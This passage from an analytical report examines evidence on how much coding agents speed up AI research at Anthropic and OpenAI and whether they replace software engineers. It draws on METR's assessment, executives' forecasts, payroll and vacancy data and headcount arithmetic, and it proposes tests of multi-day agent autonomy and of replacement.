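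Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is a nonprofit and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, as AI companies usually do for such work. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR depends on companies' goodwill for future access but still published its complaint about the redactions, which is some evidence of independence. The estimate of twofold progress therefore deserves moderate confidence, and the 80% share for AI deserves less, because readers can't see much of what METR based it on.

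### How all of these findings can be true

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff also said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work in October, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is far above the twofold increase in the pace of progress, but the two can be compatible because the work that agents speed up is only part of what it takes to produce a better model.

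Suppose that writing code, setting up experiments and similar work once took half of the time needed to improve a model. The other half went on waiting for training runs, deciding what to try and interpreting results. If agents made the first half 12 times faster and left the second unchanged, the whole process would take 54% as long as before:

0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54

Progress would then be about 1.85 times as fast. Even if agents did their half instantly, it would be at most twice as fast. The even split is hypothetical, but it shows how Claude could write nearly all of Anthropic's code and save staff a great deal of time while progress only doubled.

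Whether Claude could replace anyone depends on how the remaining half is divided among the staff. If every researcher still had to plan some work, judge results and settle priorities with colleagues, Claude could do most of the company's tasks but couldn't take over any complete job. The remaining duties would resemble those that staff said Opus 4.6 couldn't handle in February.

Neither the code share nor the benchmark index measures those duties directly. The index can rise quickly as models improve at well-specified tasks, even if they remain poor at deciding what to do on the third day of an unclear project. The weaknesses of February may therefore remain despite the faster progress, and the judgment in June that Claude was not close to replacing researchers does not imply that progress is slow.

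Agents are worst at deciding which results are worth pursuing, and they may be creating more of that work. A researcher interviewed by METR said that staff used to leave some ideas untested because building each experiment took a day or two, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them.

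## Claims that AI replaces engineers, and the employment record

People who say that AI is replacing engineers may mean that it writes the code, that companies need fewer engineers, or that the occupation will disappear. Executives have made all three claims since early 2025, sometimes in the same interview. AI could write all of a company's code without any engineer losing their job, so evidence that AI writes code is weak evidence about employment.

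### Forecasts about who writes the code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions, fit the code to other people's work and judge whether it was secure. He expected programmers to become more productive as long as AI was bad at some of these tasks.

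The six months in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff asked again, Amodei said it applied to many teams, not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing closer to 50% of the code Anthropic merged. Anthropic later reported more than 90% for September 2026, so the forecast came true there at most a year late.

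Other companies moved more slowly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Respondents to a survey by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but it was clearly not "essentially all" in March 2026.

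Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Work other than coding also limits the gain, however fast AI writes code.

### Predictions about jobs

Amodei also warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs (cited in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). By June 2026, when the paper's data end, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about a tenth, but job losses had not reached the scale he warned of.

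At the March 2025 event, Amodei also said that AI would eventually be able to do everything humans can. He was 70% to 80% confident that within two to four years it could do any job a person does remotely on a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months. That range begins in March 2027, so it is too soon to judge the prediction.

中财网's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's Sam Altman once predicted the permanent loss of whole categories of jobs but no longer expects a jobs apocalypse. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Svenja Gudell, chief economist of the job site Indeed, told an audience that demand for workers was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's claim.

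### From delegated work to headcount

How many engineers a company needs depends on how much of their work agents take over, how much time people spend on that work anyway, and how much software the company wants. Suppose engineers delegate a share s of their work. Requesting, reviewing and repairing it takes them a fraction r of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. The human hours needed for each unit of output, as a share of the old hours, are then:

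h = (1 − s) + s × r

If s is 0.8 and r is 0.25, h is 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4, and each engineer produces 2.5 times as much as before. A company that wants the same amount of software then needs 60% fewer engineers. If it wants 2.5 times as much software, it needs the same number of engineers, and if it wants four times as much, it needs 60% more.

Agents that often fail raise r. Let p be the chance that an agent completes a delegated task unaided, and f the time an engineer needs to put a failure right, as a fraction of the original time. If requests and reviews take 15% of the original time, then:

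r = 0.15 + (1 − p) × f

The table shows the change in headcount when s is 0.8 and the company wants no extra software. The middle two success rates are OpenAI's October 2026 figures for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours.

| Unaided success | r if repairs take half the original time | Change in headcount | r if the engineer starts again | Change in headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
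| 80% | 0.25 | −60% | 0.35 | −52% |
| 46% | 0.42 | −46% | 0.69 | −25% |
| 35% | 0.48 | −42% | 0.80 | −16% |
| 10% | 0.60 | −32% | 1.05 | +4% |

When failures take little work to repair, a company could cut nearly a third of its engineers even if agents almost always needed help. When every failure means starting again, agents that succeed 10% of the time take more effort than they save, and engineers would stop using them. Based on METR's 2025 study of code that maintainers might merge, an engineer would spend 67 minutes on a 78-minute task, so r is 0.86 and headcount would fall by only 11%.

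The elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same total at any price, so if the price falls to 40% of its old level, they buy 2.5 times as much. If engineers' time were the only cost of software and companies passed on all the savings, an elasticity of 1 would keep headcount unchanged. Headcount would fall by 37% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 58% at 1.5. But software has other costs too. If engineers' time makes up half the price, the same savings lower the price by only 30%, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.6 to keep headcount unchanged.

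The calculation also treats all engineers as interchangeable. Suppose a team has five junior and five senior engineers, and agents take over 80% of the juniors' work. The seniors review that work, which again takes a quarter of the time it originally took to do. The team could then produce the same output with one junior and six seniors. If demand grew by 43%, the team would have ten people again, but between eight and nine would be senior. Total employment can therefore stay the same while the mix of engineers being hired changes a lot.

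### Companies that adopted coding agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is the best test of this arithmetic. It uses records of about 300 million work events, including code changes, project tasks and calendar entries, at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the changes at early adopters with those at companies that adopted later or not at all. The comparison isolates the effect of AI only if the companies would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

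After companies adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished tasks hardly rose, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also estimated how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that bigger tasks were hiding a real gain.

They trace the missing output to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Agents raised s, but r stayed high. If s were 0.8, a 12% output gain would imply an r of about 0.87, almost the same as the r from METR's figures. But engineers at these companies probably delegated much less than 80% of their work.

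Employment didn't change significantly either. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in companies' total staff and of more than 13.8% in their engineers. So agents had not let the average adopter cut its engineers by half, but the data are compatible with a cut of a tenth. Some companies have announced layoffs because of AI and others have announced more hiring, but these announcements are weak evidence about the average company. The data end before the models of late 2026 came out.

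A survey by the software company Atlassian suggests that review is still a burden. The share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. The survey may overstate the drop in time saved, since the models got better over that year and developers may have forgotten how long the work took without them.

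Anthropic's engineers delegate nearly all their coding to AI, but the company has kept them. In September 2025 Amodei joked that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". A year later, an Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress.

### Vacancies and hiring

Demand for software engineers fell sharply before agents could do much of their work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, software engineering was the only field in which vacancies more than doubled in 2022, but by 2025 its vacancies were 34% below their 2020 level. Vacancies across all jobs rose 10% from 2020 to 2025. A company that overhired in 2022 would have stopped hiring in 2023 even without AI.

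Software vacancies have since partly recovered, mostly for experienced people. In early 2026, US software vacancies were almost 15% higher than in February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, while vacancies overall had fallen 7%. Software vacancies were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior positions accounted for 69% of software vacancies on Indeed at that time, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the site's research arm. It also found that senior positions made up 71% of the increase in software vacancies in the year to May 2026, and that 37% of the increase came from jobs with AI in the title.

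Between 2022 and 2026, vacancies generally fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but over the past year vacancies in those occupations have also recovered most. This supports Gudell's claim about growth, though the growth started from a low base. It doesn't show that agents caused the recovery, because the occupations where vacancies had fallen furthest also had the most room to recover.

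More recent figures are weaker. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data on more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Their open engineering positions grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer than in March. Indeed's 15% may differ from this 2.5% because the two figures cover different employers and dates.

Vacancies are also a poor guide to hiring. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Hiring has fallen every year since that peak. Since January 2024, vacancies have risen 44% while hiring has dropped 17%. Rachitsky takes this to mean that good engineers are getting harder to find. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to research suggesting that AI leads employers to post jobs they are less serious about filling, presumably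 because it makes job ads so easy to write.

Product managers, who decide what a team should build, have done better than engineers. Their share of hiring in five core technology roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%, the only share to grow. If agents mainly speed up coding, companies would need relatively more people to choose what the agents work on. Epoch AI and METR also found models weakest at this work. A shift in the kinds of companies that are hiring could produce the same change.

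### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on who is missing out on work. They use payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for US employers, to follow the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers in any month. They divide occupations into five groups by how well language models could do their tasks, then compare employment by age. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service staff.

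Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew about 10%.

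Employment fell substantially for some young workers, including software developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the drop for young developers at 20%.

The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer new workers, not because they dismissed young people. Young people became less likely to leave their employers at every level of exposure to AI, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed jobs. Companies would probably hire less if AI agents were taking over beginners' tasks and they wanted to avoid layoffs, but they also hire less when they are nervous about the economy.

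The second argument comes from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who attributes the trouble to a job market in which employers neither hire nor fire much (Fortune, 2026). Such a market could hurt young people in exposed occupations most, because these jobs often require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later, when they need employers to be hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

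They also tested other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table gives the employment change for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
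| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes the results very little. Rates seemed a plausible explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The adjustment may miss how expensive borrowing affected software companies, because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that make goods. However, the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall.

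Education is a stronger alternative explanation, since adjusting for it halves the gap. After all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically significant. Young graduates may be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

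If over-hiring explained the decline, exposed occupations would have lost their pandemic gains and then stabilised. Their employment of young workers, relative to the least exposed occupations, had risen about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It was back at roughly that level by November 2022, and then fell another 17 points. The gap is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms, so the slump in technology can't explain the overall pattern. The slump could still explain much of the fall in developers' employment, because excluding developers from the data doesn't show why their own employment fell. For the same reason, the exclusions can't rule out an effect on developers from a 2022 US tax change that stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development.

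Employment losses among young workers are largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, which is evidence that AI is involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate these occupations from ones where people use AI to learn or to improve their own work, and found no such pattern in the second group. None of the rival explanations obviously predicts this difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

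The gap may be smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where many software engineers work, with gaps of 23 and 21 points.

AI has plausibly reduced the hiring of young developers, adding to a slump that began without it. It probably accounts for only part of the 20% fall.

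### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month across all occupations, not only engineering. The bank sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

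The count includes only announced layoffs that a company attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes, vacancies that never open and teams that shrink as people leave, which seem to be the main ways companies have adjusted. Goldman's own model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, more than twice the average number of announced layoffs. The count may also include jobs that AI didn't replace, since a company cutting costs may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient.

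The monthly figures vary too much to track the models' abilities. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, the highest ever, and 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year, although agents improved between those months. Companies may have finished a round of reorganisation or changed the reasons they gave for layoffs. Andy Challenger of the firm suggested in April that companies were spending money on AI that would otherwise have paid for jobs, whether or not AI was doing the work. For example, a company might dismiss 50 engineers to pay for data centres, which would be a job cut caused by AI even though no agent had replaced the engineers.

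Layoffs and reduced hiring also affect different people. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that among people who are laid off, those aged 35 and over fare worst. Young technology workers have a higher unemployment rate than technology workers as a whole, but many of them were never hired. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an August note in which Goldman called AI's effects on hiring clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

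### Jobs lost without autonomy, and autonomy without lost jobs

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was already 15% behind in July 2025. GPT-5, released the next month, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and no model could be trusted with several days of work. If AI caused even part of that shortfall, it did so by doing short tasks while people checked the results. Over the next 11 months, METR's time horizons for the best models rose past 12 hours, while the shortfall grew by only four percentage points. Employment doesn't seem to follow the time horizon at all closely.

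The formula explains why. An agent that can't work for longer than two hours may still take over 80% of a team's work if engineers divide it into two-hour tasks. With r at 0.25, the same output needs 60% fewer people. Another agent might complete a five-day project alone, so reliably that r is 0.05. If such self-contained projects make up only a fifth of the team's work and the agent does nothing else, h is 0.81. The company could then cut 19% of its engineers, or none if demand for its software rose by 23%.

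Long-running agents may also do work that no company would have paid people to do. Toub said that GitHub couldn't have afforded to rewrite the Copilot runtime without agents, and Sumner began the Bun port as an experiment. Both estimated that their projects saved years of engineers' time, but if the alternative was to leave the old code in place, no engineer lost a job because of either project.

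## What would count as evidence for or against

Agents translated all of Bun in 11 days, but in tests by OpenAI's researchers, agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Part of this difference comes from how the evidence was collected. The table compares the methods behind the main pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Who chose the task? | What decided success? | Could people intervene? | Could the goal change? | Do the results include failures? |
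|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | METR's researchers | Mostly software | No | No | Yes |
| SWE-Marathon | Its organisers, who wanted hard projects | Hidden tests | No | No | Yes |
| MirrorCode | Its developers | Exact match with the original program's output | No | No | Yes |
| Maintainers' review of AI-written changes | Benchmark designers, from real open-source problems | Maintainers | No | No | Yes |
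| Epoch AI's own office work | Epoch AI's staff | Staff, using the standard for employees | No | No | Yes, but tasks drop out once models master them |
| Bun, the Copilot runtime and the long proofs | The people who ran the projects | Compilers, tests or proof checkers, with some human review | Yes | Only for the Copilot runtime | No |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | Researchers who needed the work | An AI classifier | Yes, but a task with help isn't an unaided success | Probably | Yes, apart from uncertain outcomes |
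| Anthropic's staff survey | Nobody, since it asked about a whole job | Staff opinion | Yes | Yes | Only those that staff remembered |
| Payroll records | Employers | Nothing, since they show only who has a job | Yes | Yes | No |

In the published projects, engineers picked work that suited agents, stepped in when it went wrong and had little reason to publicise failures. OpenAI's tasks came from researchers who needed the results, and its unaided success rate is the share of tasks the agent completed without any correction. The same agent could therefore look far better in the published projects than on OpenAI's measure.

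Most of the rows differ in several properties, so the table can't show how much each one matters. The maintainers' review comes closest to isolating one, because maintainers and automatic tests judged the same code; the maintainers were much stricter.

None of the evidence combines several days of work, a goal that can change, users who judge the result, no human help and a full count of failures. OpenAI's records come closest, but the published rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours.

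### Tests of sustained autonomy

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation, ranging from controlled trials to software that logs how researchers spend their time. It recommends using several together, because each has gaps that others can fill.

A research organisation could start by commissioning 60 software projects that would each take a skilled person 24 to 40 hours and wouldn't copy an existing program. Three engineers would do each project separately and an AI agent would attempt it once, all with the same written instructions and no further help. The people who asked for the software would then accept or reject each version without knowing who made it.

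The projects shouldn't have a reference program, because recent progress may not carry over to work without one. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but all three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers.

A company might accept an 80% success rate for ordinary work and want 95% for important work. With 60 projects, an agent would have to succeed on at least 54 to show with 95% confidence that its true rate was above 80%, and on all 60 to show that it was above 95%. A score of 42 or lower would rule out an 80% rate and count against sustained autonomy, while a score from 43 to 53 would not show whether the rate was above or below 80%. These thresholds assume that the projects are independent and a fair sample of the work.

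Timing three people per project would also make the task lengths more trustworthy than METR's, since in January most of the lengths for METR's longest tasks were estimates. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals of METR's horizons by 14%. Fithian recommends checking that human time still predicts how hard a task is for AI as benchmarks add longer tasks.

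The engineers would cost $864,000 at an assumed $150 an hour and an average of 32 hours per project. Sixty agent runs at $2,600 each, the price of one 19-day MirrorCode run, would add $156,000. If reviewers spent four hours on each of the 240 versions, the total would reach nearly $1.2 million. Testers could reuse the human results for later models as long as the projects stayed private.

Company records would be a cheaper and more realistic source of evidence. OpenAI could extend its success rates to tasks that would take a person 16 to 40 hours, or two to five working days. Before an agent started a task, the researcher would write down how long a person would need and what the finished work had to do. If agents completed at least 80% of the tasks unaided, with every uncertain outcome counted as a failure, that would be evidence that they can do multi-day work on their own. A rate below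 50%, with every uncertain outcome counted as a success, would be evidence that they can't.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the conclusion. If agents completed 130 of 200 tasks unaided and another 40 had uncertain outcomes, the success rate would be 81% without those 40 but could be as low as 65% with them. Researchers would also need to give agents a random share of the long tasks they would normally do themselves, so that the rate didn't depend on which tasks they chose to delegate.

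Half an hour of record-keeping per task would cost about $15,000 for 200 tasks, but a company may worry more about what competitors could learn from the figures. Naam has called on Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive measures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Outside auditors can also help if they have the right to disclose gaps. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could disclose whether its findings depended on evidence the company had redacted, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

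To test how agents cope with changing requirements, a company could have them maintain live services, such as booking sites, for eight weeks. Users would report faults and ask for new features, some of which would conflict with earlier decisions. These requests shouldn't count as interventions, because an engineer would receive them too. But a user who asks for refunds and adds that the agent should check how it rounds currencies would be giving it a hint. The testers should write the requests in advance and send the same ones, on the same days, to engineers maintaining copies of the services.

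A test with ten services would favour autonomy if the agents, without human correction, met as many requests as the engineers, had no more downtime and lost no customer data. It would count against autonomy if people had to take over several services, or if the agents' changes became slower and less reliable each week while the engineers' did not. A shorter test could miss this decline, because a bad design may cause no trouble until someone has to extend it.

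One engineer would cost $48,000 per service for the eight weeks. The agent would cost about $134,000 at $2,400 a day, which the median OpenAI researcher used in October, and nearly $1.3 million at the $23,000 a day that Udinmwen reports for top users. Routine maintenance may need much less, but the testers should publish the agent's cost, because an agent that works entirely alone could still be a poor replacement for an engineer if it costs more.

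Chan and colleagues propose listing the actions that AI systems may take and the human approval each one requires. Such a list would quickly show how far a company trusts its agents. If an agent needs permission for every release, the company is not relying on it to maintain a service alone.

### Tests of replacement

An agent could pass all of these tests and still leave much of an engineer's job undone. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis of which parts of their work software engineers believe are hard to automate. These are deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it, and having the deep understanding of the code and the business that the first two require. A test of whether agents can replace engineers has to cover these parts of the job.

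A large company could randomly assign each new project to a team of ten engineers or to a team of six with a bigger budget for agents. Each team would handle everything from the first talks with users to the release. Random assignment would stop managers from giving the small teams the easy projects. Six months after the release, engineers who didn't know the team's size would count the faults and measure how long it takes to add a new feature.

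If each project lasted three months, a smaller team would save 12 engineer-months. This would be evidence for partial replacement if the smaller team's software was as useful as the larger team's and needed no more repair. It would be evidence against replacement if the extra repairs took 12 engineer-months or more.

Chan and colleagues propose a trial that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, with fixed rules for how people may help. If the mixed teams did best, people would still be contributing something that the AI lacked. To judge quality, they suggest randomly sampling AI-written work and recording what review it received, when anyone found a defect and how serious it was. They caution that a company's existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make the AI's work look better than it is.

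Testing whether an agent is a drop-in replacement for an engineer requires a separate comparison, in which the agent takes one engineer's place on an otherwise unchanged team. It would pass if it met the same standards as a new engineer and its colleagues spent no more time helping it than they would a new engineer. It would fail if they had to take over its planning or attend meetings in its place.

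The company would have paid for most of this work anyway. For 40 projects, two reviewers spending 20 hours on each would cost $240,000, although a failed project could cost far more. The bigger problem is that the results would take nine months, during which METR's time horizons would double two and a half times at their recent pace. A failure might therefore no longer apply to the newest models, though a success would still be good evidence.

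A trial like this would be more informative than a company's headcount, which also depends on budgets and the job market. Chan and colleagues also expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because people would still be doing the tasks that limit how fast everything else gets done. A company could therefore keep all its engineers, or hire more, until shortly before it no longer needed them.

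The AI Futures Project uses a much more demanding test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say AI becomes a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. If a company faced a similar choice about engineers, choosing the AI would be evidence for full replacement, and choosing the people would be evidence against it. A company that chose the people could still lay off half its engineers if it needed only the other half.

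It would be easy to ask managers whether they would rather give up their engineers or their agents, but their answers would be guesses, like those of the OpenAI staff who said how much headcount they would give up for agents. A company could get some evidence by having all its engineers take the same week off while its agents kept working, then comparing the usable work with what the engineers produced in a week without agents. For a company that already depends on agents, the week without them would probably be the more expensive of the two.

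Staff surveys can provide evidence about both autonomy and replacement if the definitions stay fixed and someone later checks the answers. METR reviewed Anthropic's survey and recommended explaining what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Questions about productivity also need a fixed definition of speedup. In Cotra's definition, a tenfold speedup means that a researcher can think, read and do everything else ten times faster. That is worth more than a team of ten, which rarely gets ten times as much done, so a respondent who had the team in mind could give a higher number for the same benefit.

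Staff could also forecast specific events, such as whether an agent will finish a named week-long project unaided by March. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the agent succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. High forecasts from people with good past scores would be evidence that agents can work autonomously, or that they can replace engineers if the questions were about a colleague's whole job. Low forecasts from those people would be evidence against, as would agents mostly failing when staff were confident they would succeed. Surveying 50 people for half an hour every quarter would cost about $15,000 a year.

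A forecast with dates and numbers can still be hard to score if its question is imprecise. Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR's November figure falls well inside that range, but it comes from harder tasks, so whether the forecast was good depends on which tasks count.

Scoring also shows when a forecaster's model is wrong. Using METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that speed by November below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, a forecast that can also be tested soon.

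### Popular evidence that is weak on its own

People may cite lines of code so often because they are easy to count. OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, lists lines of code changed as an output of its research, though the company had said in September that such figures were hard to interpret because their relationship to research progress was uncertain. The count goes up when an agent writes 500 lines for a feature that needs 100, and again when someone has to fix them. The number of finished features still in use six months later would be a better measure.

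Running time is a poor measure of what an agent achieved. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching increase in scientific output. Journalists also confuse running time with task length. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's tasks took agents four to eight hours, but that was OpenAI's estimate of how long the tasks would take a person.

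One impressive project doesn't show how often similar projects fail. Companies could make these projects much stronger evidence by announcing them in advance and promising to publish the outcome, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. They should also publish a log of every human intervention.

Executives' statements about layoffs can mislead too. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible. An article in Machine Learning Times calls this and similar stories "AI washing", or blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. An article from the London School of Economics calls it a mistake to infer a model's effect on work from what it can do. A layoff announcement would be better evidence if the company reported a year later who or what was doing the work and how many people it had hired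 back.
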